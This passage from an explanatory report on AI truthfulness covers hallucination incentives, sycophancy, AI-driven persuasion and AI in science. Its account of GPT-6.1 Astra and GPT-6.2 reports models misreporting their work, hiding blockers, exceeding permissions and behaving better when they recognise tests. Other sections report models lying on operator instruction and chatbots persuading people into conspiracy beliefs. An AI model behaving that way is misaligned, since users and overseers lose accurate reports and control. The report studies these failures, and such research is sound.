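This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so the model does best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. The table shows the results for a model that is 60 per cent sure.

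| Required confidence (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score from guessing at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, a guess can only raise the model's score. At t = 0.75, a model with a 60 per cent chance of being right gains 1 point if it is right and loses 3 if it is wrong, so answering loses it 0.6 points on average and it should decline.

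AA-Omniscience takes off one point for a wrong answer, which matches a threshold of 0.5. A model that is 60 per cent sure should therefore answer, and it will be wrong four times in ten. That may be fine for a pub quiz, but it's far too low a bar for a drug dose. Under a penalty of 3, the figures in the earlier table would give Carbon about 45 points and Fable 5.1 about 2. (Both models might have declined more often if the penalty had been higher.)

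Kalai and colleagues don't think extra tests for hallucination will solve the problem, because developers will keep competing on the main tests. They want those tests to stop penalising models for expressing doubt. Artificial Analysis has taken a step in this direction with a test of legal work that gives a document no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

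The paper shows that the incentive exists, but it doesn't measure how much hallucination the incentive causes. Hallucination rates vary widely between models, which suggests that developers have a choice. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, had a rate of 4 per cent on AA-Omniscience, while the figures for Fable 5.1 imply a rate of almost 70 per cent. Both are among the most advanced models of 2026, so guessing doesn't seem to be unavoidable in capable models.

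### User ratings and web pages

Post-training can also teach a model to agree with people. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that praised almost anything users wrote. One user said on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions, such as a thumbs up. Those reactions are a poor guide in a case like this, because someone who has just decided to stop a medicine can't easily judge whether an answer supporting that decision is wrong.

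Web search helps with rare facts, since a model that can look up a birthday doesn't have to remember it, but it also causes errors of another kind. The page may be wrong, and a model that reports it accurately will then give a false answer, like the insurer's chatbot with last year's policy. That answer may be more convincing because it comes with a link. Models can also misread good pages. If 95 per cent of the pages are right and the model reports 95 per cent of them correctly, only about 90 per cent of its answers will be sound. The problem is worse for news, where a page may be out of date within hours. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models with search. When a search finds nothing useful, the model must still either guess or say "I don't know", and guessing still scores better on the usual tests.

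### When the model knows better

In some cases, a model says something false even though it represents the truth. The MASK benchmark tests for this by asking a neutral question and then raising the same matter in a situation where a lie would be useful. A model that contradicts its first answer counts as dishonest, even if that answer was wrong.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure among the benchmark's more than 1,500 examples. Some prompts give the model a reason to deny a well-known fact. Others use hidden instructions to give it private facts and encourage it to tell the user something different. The rest push it to stand by a falsehood it has already told, make up statistics, continue a draft that contains false claims, or write disinformation on request.

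Some of this may not be lying. A user who asks for disinformation knows that it's false, so a model that writes it hasn't deceived anyone yet. This argument is much weaker when the instructions are hidden. If an insurer instructs its chatbot to say that a policy excludes an operation, the customer doesn't know that the chatbot was told to say so.

Even recent models will assert things they know to be false when an operator instructs them to. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more willing to follow such instructions when it judged that the falsehood would do little harm. This leaves the model to judge the harm, though it may know very little about the user.

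### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Many AI systems now carry out long tasks and then report on what they did. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for such tasks that it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

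Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair some software and run the tests, and the model reports that all the tests passed when it never ran them. The model normally has a record of its own actions, so a false report about its work is better evidence of dishonesty than getting someone's birthday wrong. But the press accounts give no rates and few examples, and some of what OpenAI calls deception may be confusion during a long task.

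Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a possible conflict in training. The model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete, and Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence against staying within permitted limits. Rewarding finished tasks could also favour a model that only claims to have finished, though OpenAI had not established a cause. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company planned to look for the cause and train the same pretrained model further, rewarding correct behaviour.

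Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the two models it released in November did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". A report that leaves out obstacles may contain no false sentences, so it could meet the narrow standard of truthfulness that Evans and colleagues proposed, and the user would have to ask whether anything had gone wrong.

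Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores will overstate its honesty in ordinary use. OpenAI warned in a revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### What the remedies gain and lose

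A model that declines to answer more often makes fewer errors but also gives fewer correct answers. Out of every hundred questions on AA-Omniscience, Carbon gave about 17 fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.1 and about 9 fewer right ones. Carbon's caution is worth it if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The two models come from different companies, so we can't tell from this comparison what would happen if Anthropic trained Fable 5.1 to decline more often.

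Another way to catch guesses is to ask the same question several times. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, the inconsistency alone showed that the answers were guesses. Kalai and colleagues cite several methods that use such inconsistencies, but these methods would miss a popular myth that the model repeats every time. Training a model on the missing facts is not a dependable fix either. In research by Gekhman and colleagues, which the same paper cites, additional training on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

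AI models may have become much more honest when reporting on their coding work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an article on a technology firm's website, puts the rate of dishonest summaries at 4.6 per cent for the new model and 65.2 per cent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figures come from Anthropic's own testing. The two models differ in many ways, so honesty training may not account for the whole improvement.

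Researchers can also use activation steering. They find a direction in a model's internal activity that distinguishes honest from dishonest answers, then push the activity toward honesty as the model responds. Ren and colleagues found that simple methods of this general kind improved honesty on MASK. Steering brings a model's statements closer to its beliefs, but it can't correct a false belief.

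Making a model less flattering doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to OpenAI, the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of its measures, though fewer than the model it had offered in August. Infobae reports that answers to a set of health questions became about 12 per cent shorter. The score on those questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, even after an adjustment for length, and on a harder set it fell from 27.2 to 22.8. OpenAI changed both length and tone, so the results can't show which change made the answers worse. It also published no comparative figures on flattery, so it is impossible to say how much the update reduced it.

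## Do people who consult AI end up with truer beliefs?

A chatbot can give a correct answer without changing what anyone believes. So researchers test whether people learn the truth from AI by asking them what they believe before and after a conversation.

The best-known experiments of this kind deal with conspiracy theories. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 people who believed in one. Each person described the theory, explained why they found it convincing and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A version of GPT-4 then argued against the theory, responding to their reasons, while a comparison group talked to it about something else. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop was still there two months later. Many psychologists had expected such beliefs to survive any short argument,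 because they thought people held them out of distrust or group loyalty.

### Which part of the conversation works

The AI might have succeeded because it seemed neutral, because it was friendly, or because its long replies wore people down. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations by changing one feature at a time in two experiments involving 2,193 American adults. Participants' initial confidence in their chosen theory averaged about 81.

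| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (GPT-4) | Nothing | 10.9 |
| 1 | The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | The AI's replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| 1 | Participants expected a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | The rated statement left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
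| 1 | Participants rated their belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
| 1 | The AI could not use facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| 2 (GPT-5.2) | Nothing | 14.6 |
| 2 | The AI sent one tailored message | 11.8 |
| 2 | The conversation was about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only the ban on facts and argument substantially weakened the effect. Under that ban, the AI still told participants that the theory was false, but it relied on analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking them to think of the victims of 9/11. It made less than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the rest of the experiment. The AI may not have caused all of the remaining 3.8-point drop in belief, since belief also fell slightly among people who had talked about unrelated topics such as cats and dogs.

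The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the original effect, so a friendly or neutral manner may still help a little. Across three experiments, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale went with about 2 more points of belief change, though people with fairly low trust still changed their beliefs by about 11 points. In work by Boissin and colleagues, which the paper cites, the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

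Most believers in the second experiment kept their belief, but 23 per cent of those who had thought their theory more likely true than false came to think it more likely false, compared with 1.5 per cent of those who discussed something else. The participants were paid volunteers from an online panel, better educated and less religious than Americans in general. They had agreed to complete a survey, so they read replies they might otherwise have ignored. The researchers measured belief straight after the conversation, so the evidence that the change lasts comes from the 2024 work.

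These results are encouraging for truthful AI because they suggest that people respond to evidence even on subjects where they seem least likely to. But they don't show that evidence has to be true to persuade people. An AI arguing against well-known conspiracy theories about the moon landing or President Kennedy's death can draw on decades of accurate published rebuttals, but someone arguing for those theories can cite evidence too.

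### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could strengthen or weaken belief in conspiracy theories among 2,724 Americans. Participants chose a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75. They then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. The paper's three studies all used GPT-4o, with different safeguards.

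| Version of GPT-4o | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 points | −11.2 points |

In the first two studies, the chatbot was about as good at spreading conspiracy beliefs as at reducing them. One participant began 49 per cent sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and ended 99 per cent sure after the chatbot described alleged classified documents and laboratory tests. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, since standard GPT-4o promoted the theories as readily as the version without them.

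Participants also rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more than it did among people whose chatbot had argued against the theory. A company choosing between the two chatbots by these ratings would have picked the misleading one. The ratings may have been higher partly because everyone had chosen a theory they found somewhat credible, so the chatbot that supported it was agreeing with them.

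Truth had one advantage, in that it more often produced large changes in belief. With the safeguards removed, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the first study, the researchers told the misled participants what had happened, and another chatbot rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 17.7 points, to slightly below where it had started. But people outside an experiment rarely get a detailed rebuttal minutes after a chatbot has misled them. Because the researchers corrected everyone immediately, the study can't show how long the false beliefs would otherwise have lasted.

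### An instruction to be accurate

The third study, with 818 participants, is the most direct test of truthfulness as a safeguard. The researchers used standard GPT-4o and again told it to argue for or against a theory, but added that its arguments must always be accurate and truthful as well as persuasive.

The model largely followed the instruction. An AI fact-checker with access to the web rated every claim from 0 to 100. Claims averaged 90 in conversations promoting a theory, up from 77 in the second study, compared with 91 in conversations opposing one. The instruction made the chatbot about 60 per cent less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, while its arguments against them remained roughly as effective as before.

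The model failed to promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to. It often began by supporting the theory, then brought in accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. In those conversations, belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points on average.

In the rest of the conversations, the model went on promoting the theory. The published averages imply that belief rose by about 8 points in these conversations, roughly two-thirds of the rise in the second study. The paper reports a 67 per cent reduction, but its averages suggest that 67 per cent of the rise remained. So a little under half of the instruction's benefit came from conversations in which the model changed sides, and most of the remainder came from weaker arguments.

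The accurate arguments could still mislead people by including a suspicious fact and leaving out the innocent explanation, which psychologists call paltering. In the third study, belief rose by 8.2 points even in the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims. Evans and colleagues suggest that users counter this with follow-up questions, but the study did not test whether asking for the evidence against a theory protected people better.

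The safeguard also works only if the operator includes the instruction, and anyone running a disinformation campaign would leave it out. A developer would therefore have to train the model to be accurate whatever its operator wanted. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues present the instruction only as a proof of concept. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be better at refusing requests to deceive people, or at persuading people with carefully chosen truths.

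### Why persuasive models made more false claims

Conspiracy theories are unusual because the accurate evidence is mostly on one side, whereas both sides of an ordinary political question usually have some. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade nearly 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. They then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

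About 81 per cent of the claims were more accurate than inaccurate, but the most persuasive models and methods tended to be less accurate. The most persuasive of eight strategies was to tell the model to provide facts and evidence, which made it 27 per cent more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. This instruction also made it less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under this strategy, compared with 78 per cent under the others. For GPT-4.5, the share was 56 per cent compared with 70 in one experiment, and 72 compared with 82 in another.

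The likely explanation is that persuasion depends on the number of claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion on a 100-point scale. When told to use facts, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other strategies. At the accuracy rates above, this means roughly ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two. A model that has ten solid facts about rail fares but has to produce 25 will presumably add 15 weaker ones.

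On this account, the false claims are a by-product, and the model would be just as persuasive if the additional claims were true. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for this. When they told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims had no clear link with persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

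Training for persuasion also made models less accurate. In one method, the researchers generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and chose the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. OpenAI's own training seems to have had a similar effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

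If false claims add little, developers could remove them without making models much less persuasive. This fits the third conspiracy study, where arguments against the theories worked about as well with the accuracy instruction as without it. Arguments for the theories probably became less persuasive because fewer facts supported them. In a dispute about inheritance tax, a truthful AI could presumably find enough accurate material to persuade people of either side.

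The participants reported how far they agreed with political positions, many of which are neither true nor false. The results therefore show that people heard many inaccurate claims while changing their opinions, but not how many of those claims they believed. An AI system also rated the accuracy of the claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample, which is good agreement, but it could still have misjudged some claims.

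A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. The participants were paid and talked for nine minutes on average, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to spend that long discussing politics with a chatbot outside an experiment. Warnings may weaken the effect, as the title of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) indicates.

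### Looking things up

In a survey of British adults just after the July 2024 general election, 32 per cent of chatbot users said they had used one to research politics or current affairs before the vote. That amounts to about 13 per cent of eligible voters. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) report the survey in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, along with a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

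In the trial, 1,147 people rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots, and rated the statements again. Belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. The chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for the search engine users.

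In a second trial, with 1,711 people, the researchers secretly told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction made participants' beliefs less accurate than those of people using ordinary GPT-4o. This is hard to reconcile with the conspiracy studies. The results may differ because participants in this trial came with factual questions to research, which left the chatbot less room to lead the conversation.

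It is reassuring that chatbots did as well as internet search, but the result doesn't show how much a more truthful chatbot would add. Newspapers had covered the topics for years, so the correct facts probably appeared many times in the chatbots' training data. The researchers tested people immediately afterward and did not study the newest chatbots, which can search the web. Since then, many search engines have started putting an AI summary above the results.

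*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026), a small experiment, tested what people remembered a day after learning about recycling or public transport. Those who had learnt from a chatbot answered an average of 2.93 out of five questions correctly, compared with 2.07 for those who had read an essay. Scores varied so much from person to person that this difference could be due to chance.

### Feeling informed

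A conversation can also make people more confident without teaching them much. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 conversations between 152 people and a chatbot that tutored them on political issues in the United States and India. The chatbot worked from a fixed set of news articles and led people through the evidence without giving them the answers. Before and after each conversation, participants answered questions about the issue and rated how well they understood it.

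When explanations made up more of the chatbot's replies, people's confidence tended to rise more, but their knowledge did not. People who put in more effort themselves tended to learn more. Longer conversations were associated with more learning among people who used words such as "realise" and "understand", which the researchers took as signs of reflection, and among people who felt able to understand politics. For others, length made little difference.

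These are only correlations. People who reflect more may learn more from any source, and the researchers did not vary how much the chatbot explained. But a later paper from the same research group describes an experiment with 894 people in the United States and India that supports the same conclusion. People who received accurate political information from a chatbot felt that they had learnt more than those who read the same information as a list, yet they were worse at telling true claims from false ones.

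### A week later

That later paper, *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026), reports a test of whether using a fact-checking chatbot makes people better at spotting falsehoods later, without its help. The researchers used real photographs with false captions, such as a picture of a 2020 rally in Ohio that people had shared as evidence of 200,000 Amish voters registering in Pennsylvania. Participants in the United States, India and Singapore received links to sources, a written explanation, a conversation with the chatbot, or no correction. The chatbot took its users through five steps, including checking the caption against the picture and finding the source, and gave its verdict only at the end.

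Only the chatbot group became significantly better at telling true captions from false ones, and the gain was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. All three kinds of correction made people slightly less willing to share the false claims. When the researchers tested people again a week later without help, the chatbot group no longer had an advantage.

Their scores had fallen slightly relative to the group that received no correction, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Jaidka and colleagues still think the decline is real, because some separate analyses for India and Singapore found a clear drop. In India, it extended to claims the chatbot had never discussed. The American results showed no consistent decline, so the evidence that the chatbot did lasting harm is fairly weak.

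The contrast with the conspiracy experiments may come from what people had to remember. A believer who learns why a flag seemed to wave on the moon can keep that fact, and it bears directly on a theory she has thought about for years. Judging a new photograph requires a habit of checking, which one short lesson may not create. (Whether people lose such skills by relying on AI over a longer period is a separate question.)

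### When the right answer doesn't reach the patient

An accurate model can fail to help the people who use it, as a study of medical advice shows. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to say what the condition might be and what kind of care the patient needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and the others used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

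When the models were given the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 per cent, no better than people without a model. Some left out important symptoms, and others received a correct suggestion but did not include it in their answer.

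Making models more accurate might change little if many users describe their symptoms poorly or reject the right answer. Suppose 70 per cent of users describe their symptoms well enough, the model then gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of users who receive that answer accept it. About 38 per cent of all users would end up with the right answer (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6). If the model were always right when given enough information, the figure would rise to 42 per cent. If the original model instead asked good questions, so that every user gave it enough information, the figure would be 54 per cent.

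A separate trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, also found no benefit from ChatGPT. People chose the right level of care in 54.8 per cent of cases before using it and 54.2 per cent afterwards. They became worse at recognising problems they could treat at home. Accuracy rose from 53.2 to 64.5 per cent among people who used Ada, a symptom-checking app. But when their first choice was wrong and Ada's advice was right, they switched to the right choice only 37 per cent of the time.

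The models themselves have also been mediocre at choosing the right level of care. According to *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, average scores in earlier research ranged from 58 to 70 per cent for language models and from 47 to 62 per cent for the public. A more accurate model would be more useful for this task.

These trials used invented patients and models that are now old. Someone with real chest pain may describe it more fully than a volunteer working from a script, or may be too frightened to describe it well. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a chatbot that asks users for missing information about their situation so it can give more relevant answers. In a comparison with 130 people who had health questions of their own, users found it more helpful than the model it was built from. The comparison measured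 users' opinions of the two chatbots, so it can't show whether they came away with more accurate beliefs about their health.

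## What could truthful AI do for the natural sciences?

A chemist who needs the boiling point of a solvent looks it up. She could measure it herself, but she couldn't recalibrate every instrument and rerun every experiment her work depends on. Most of what a scientist knows comes from other scientists' testimony. Evans and colleagues call the ability to build on other people's statements crucial to science, and they expect AI systems to contribute more once scientists can rely on the systems' statements.

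Scientists check one another's claims less thoroughly than outsiders may imagine. Journals and conferences ask a few experts to review each paper, but the reviewers rarely repeat the work. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tells reviewers to examine the main arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, it had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

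### Reading the literature

A chatbot that answers a scientific question from memory may make up its references. Systems designed for scientists search the literature before writing. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes PaperQA2, which looks for relevant papers, ranks passages from them, summarises the best ones and writes an answer that cites them. If the evidence seems insufficient, PaperQA2 can search again or follow the papers' citations. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) draws on 45 million open-access papers and also has the model criticise its draft, retrieve more passages and revise.

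On multiple-choice questions about details in biology papers, PaperQA2 got 66 per cent of all the questions right and 85 per cent of those it answered. So it answered about 77 per cent of the questions and got about 11 per cent of the full set wrong. Human experts got 68 per cent of all the questions right but only 74 per cent of those they answered, so they got about 24 per cent of the full set wrong. PaperQA2 gave about as many right answers as the experts, and was better at declining questions it couldn't answer correctly.

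Experts in several sciences also compared OpenScholar's longer answers with answers written by other experts. They preferred OpenScholar's 51 per cent of the time when it ran on a small model and 70 per cent when it ran on GPT-4o. They preferred GPT-4o's unaided answers only 32 per cent of the time, and between 78 and 90 per cent of the references in those answers were invented. Experts may prefer a longer answer because it covers more, even if it is no more accurate, but the comparison does show how much difference searching before writing makes.

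An AI summary can cite a real paper and still overstate what it found. If a trial found that a drug reduced pain in 120 adults under 50, a summary that says the drug reduces pain extends the result to everyone. A doctor who read only that summary might give the drug to an 80-year-old. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, and asking for accuracy didn't solve the problem.

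Invented references have reached published work. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported at least 100 of them in about 50 of the more than 4,800 NeurIPS 2025 papers it had scanned. That is only about 1 per cent of the papers, but each had passed expert review. Software can easily check that a cited paper exists. It is much harder to check that the paper supports the claim, and harder still to notice that the claim is slightly too broad.

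People can also misreport an accurate search. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The search was still useful because those papers were hard to find. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, considers this kind of search the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

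### Looking for errors and fraud

A model that can read a paper closely enough to summarise it may also find errors in it, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes the checker reported and confirmed 263 (83 per cent), most of them fairly minor. PaperQA2's developers used it to look for claims in biology papers that other papers contradict, and experts agreed with about 70 per cent of the contradictions it reported.

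Results were far worse on errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 83 papers containing 91 such errors. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21 per cent of them, and only 6 per cent of the problems it reported matched an error on the list. The 6 per cent figure is probably too low, because real mistakes missing from the list counted as false alarms. Both o3 and GPT-5 are also old by now. Still, a model that finds many small errors may miss a serious one that invalidates the paper.

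False alarms matter more when the charge is fraud, because fraud is rare. If 100 of 10,000 papers were fraudulent, a checker that caught 80 of them and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the rest would flag 198 sound papers. Fewer than three in ten of the papers it flagged would be fraudulent. An editor could use such a list to decide which papers to investigate, but couldn't publish it.

Evans and colleagues suggest catching fraud earlier, by having a truthful AI system witness the collection of data. In 2020, two leading medical journals retracted Covid-19 papers that relied on hospital records from a company called Surgisphere, after independent reviewers failed to get access to the records. The 2021 paper hopes that AI witnesses could help prevent such cases. The details would vary, but in a laboratory the proposal might work as follows:

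1. The system watches the experiment through cameras and receives readings directly from the instruments.
2. When the researchers submit a paper, it compares their data with what it observed.
3. It states whether the two match, and signs the statement with a cryptographic key that only its operator holds.
4. The journal checks the signature and declines to publish the paper without it.

A scientist who changed a column of numbers after the experiment would have to hide the change from the witness. But the witness can confirm only what its sensors detected. If somebody put the wrong cells in a dish before the cameras came on, authentic readings would support a false conclusion. A researcher could also run an experiment ten times unobserved, learn which conditions gave a good result, and let the witness record only the eleventh run. Requiring her to register every run would make this harder.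 For the Surgisphere papers, the witness would have needed access to the hospitals' own systems, because the company's spreadsheet would not have shown where the numbers came from.

A witness would also miss flaws in an experiment's design unless its job included judging the design. Such honest mistakes may well do more damage to science than fabrication. The paper describes the idea in a few sentences and reports no trial, so the cost of installing trusted cameras and instruments in thousands of laboratories is unknown.

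### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check a claim entirely by itself. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails. The reader therefore doesn't have to trust the author or even follow the argument.

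She does have to read the statement of the theorem, because Lean checks only whether the proof is valid, not whether the statement is what the author meant. Suppose a model tries to prove that a company never makes a loss, and writes this as "revenue minus costs is at least zero". If it treats both amounts as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean will accept a one-line proof. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and the statement holds for every company, including those that make a loss. An assumption that can never be true causes a similar problem, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Checking the statement usually takes much less work than checking the proof, but in advanced mathematics the statement may depend on pages of definitions that only a specialist can judge.

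The largest test so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. OpenAI grouped them into 372 families, each with a main result and related arguments. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results OpenAI considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include claimed solutions to several famous questions, including the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of what computers can solve approximately.

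About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, though Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that a formal proof doesn't establish that a result is new or important. For the rest, readers have only the model's prose. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites the website Retraction Watch, a company representative said about half of the results were published without full verification.

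One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others had taken from it. OpenAI also revised 14 more to repair proofs and correct claims. OpenAI said its own audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Lean would have rejected a proof containing such an error. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

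Human checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field, number theory. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had been formally verified. Nearly eight weeks after the release, more than half of the proofs still had no Lean version. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The withdrawal rate of 0.4 per cent, or three out of 722, counts only the errors that somebody had found and couldn't fix.

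Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, and a correct proof may not help them do so. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who couldn't follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. But Hector Pasten found that the manuscripts he looked at cited other authors better, and Michael Douglas of Harvard spoke of a new era.

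Sutherland wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model had failed to solve. OpenAI had disclosed how many problems it attempted, so it hadn't hidden the failures altogether. But without seeing the problems themselves, mathematicians can't tell what kinds of question the model fails on. Knowing this would help them judge which of its unchecked proofs to doubt.

### When AI agents run the experiments

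Most empirical research has no equivalent of Lean. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on two questions from unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't find the answers online and the papers' authors could judge the results in detail. Both questions came from AI research rather than natural science. One was about describing and controlling the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model is meant to handle. Such questions are presumably easier for an agent than questions in biology or chemistry, because it can run all the experiments on a computer.

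Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model access and additional computing for its experiments. It could use the web, delegate work and ask other AI systems to review its drafts. The agents reviewed many papers, repaired faulty software and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They then wrote two papers, which the original authors rejected with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

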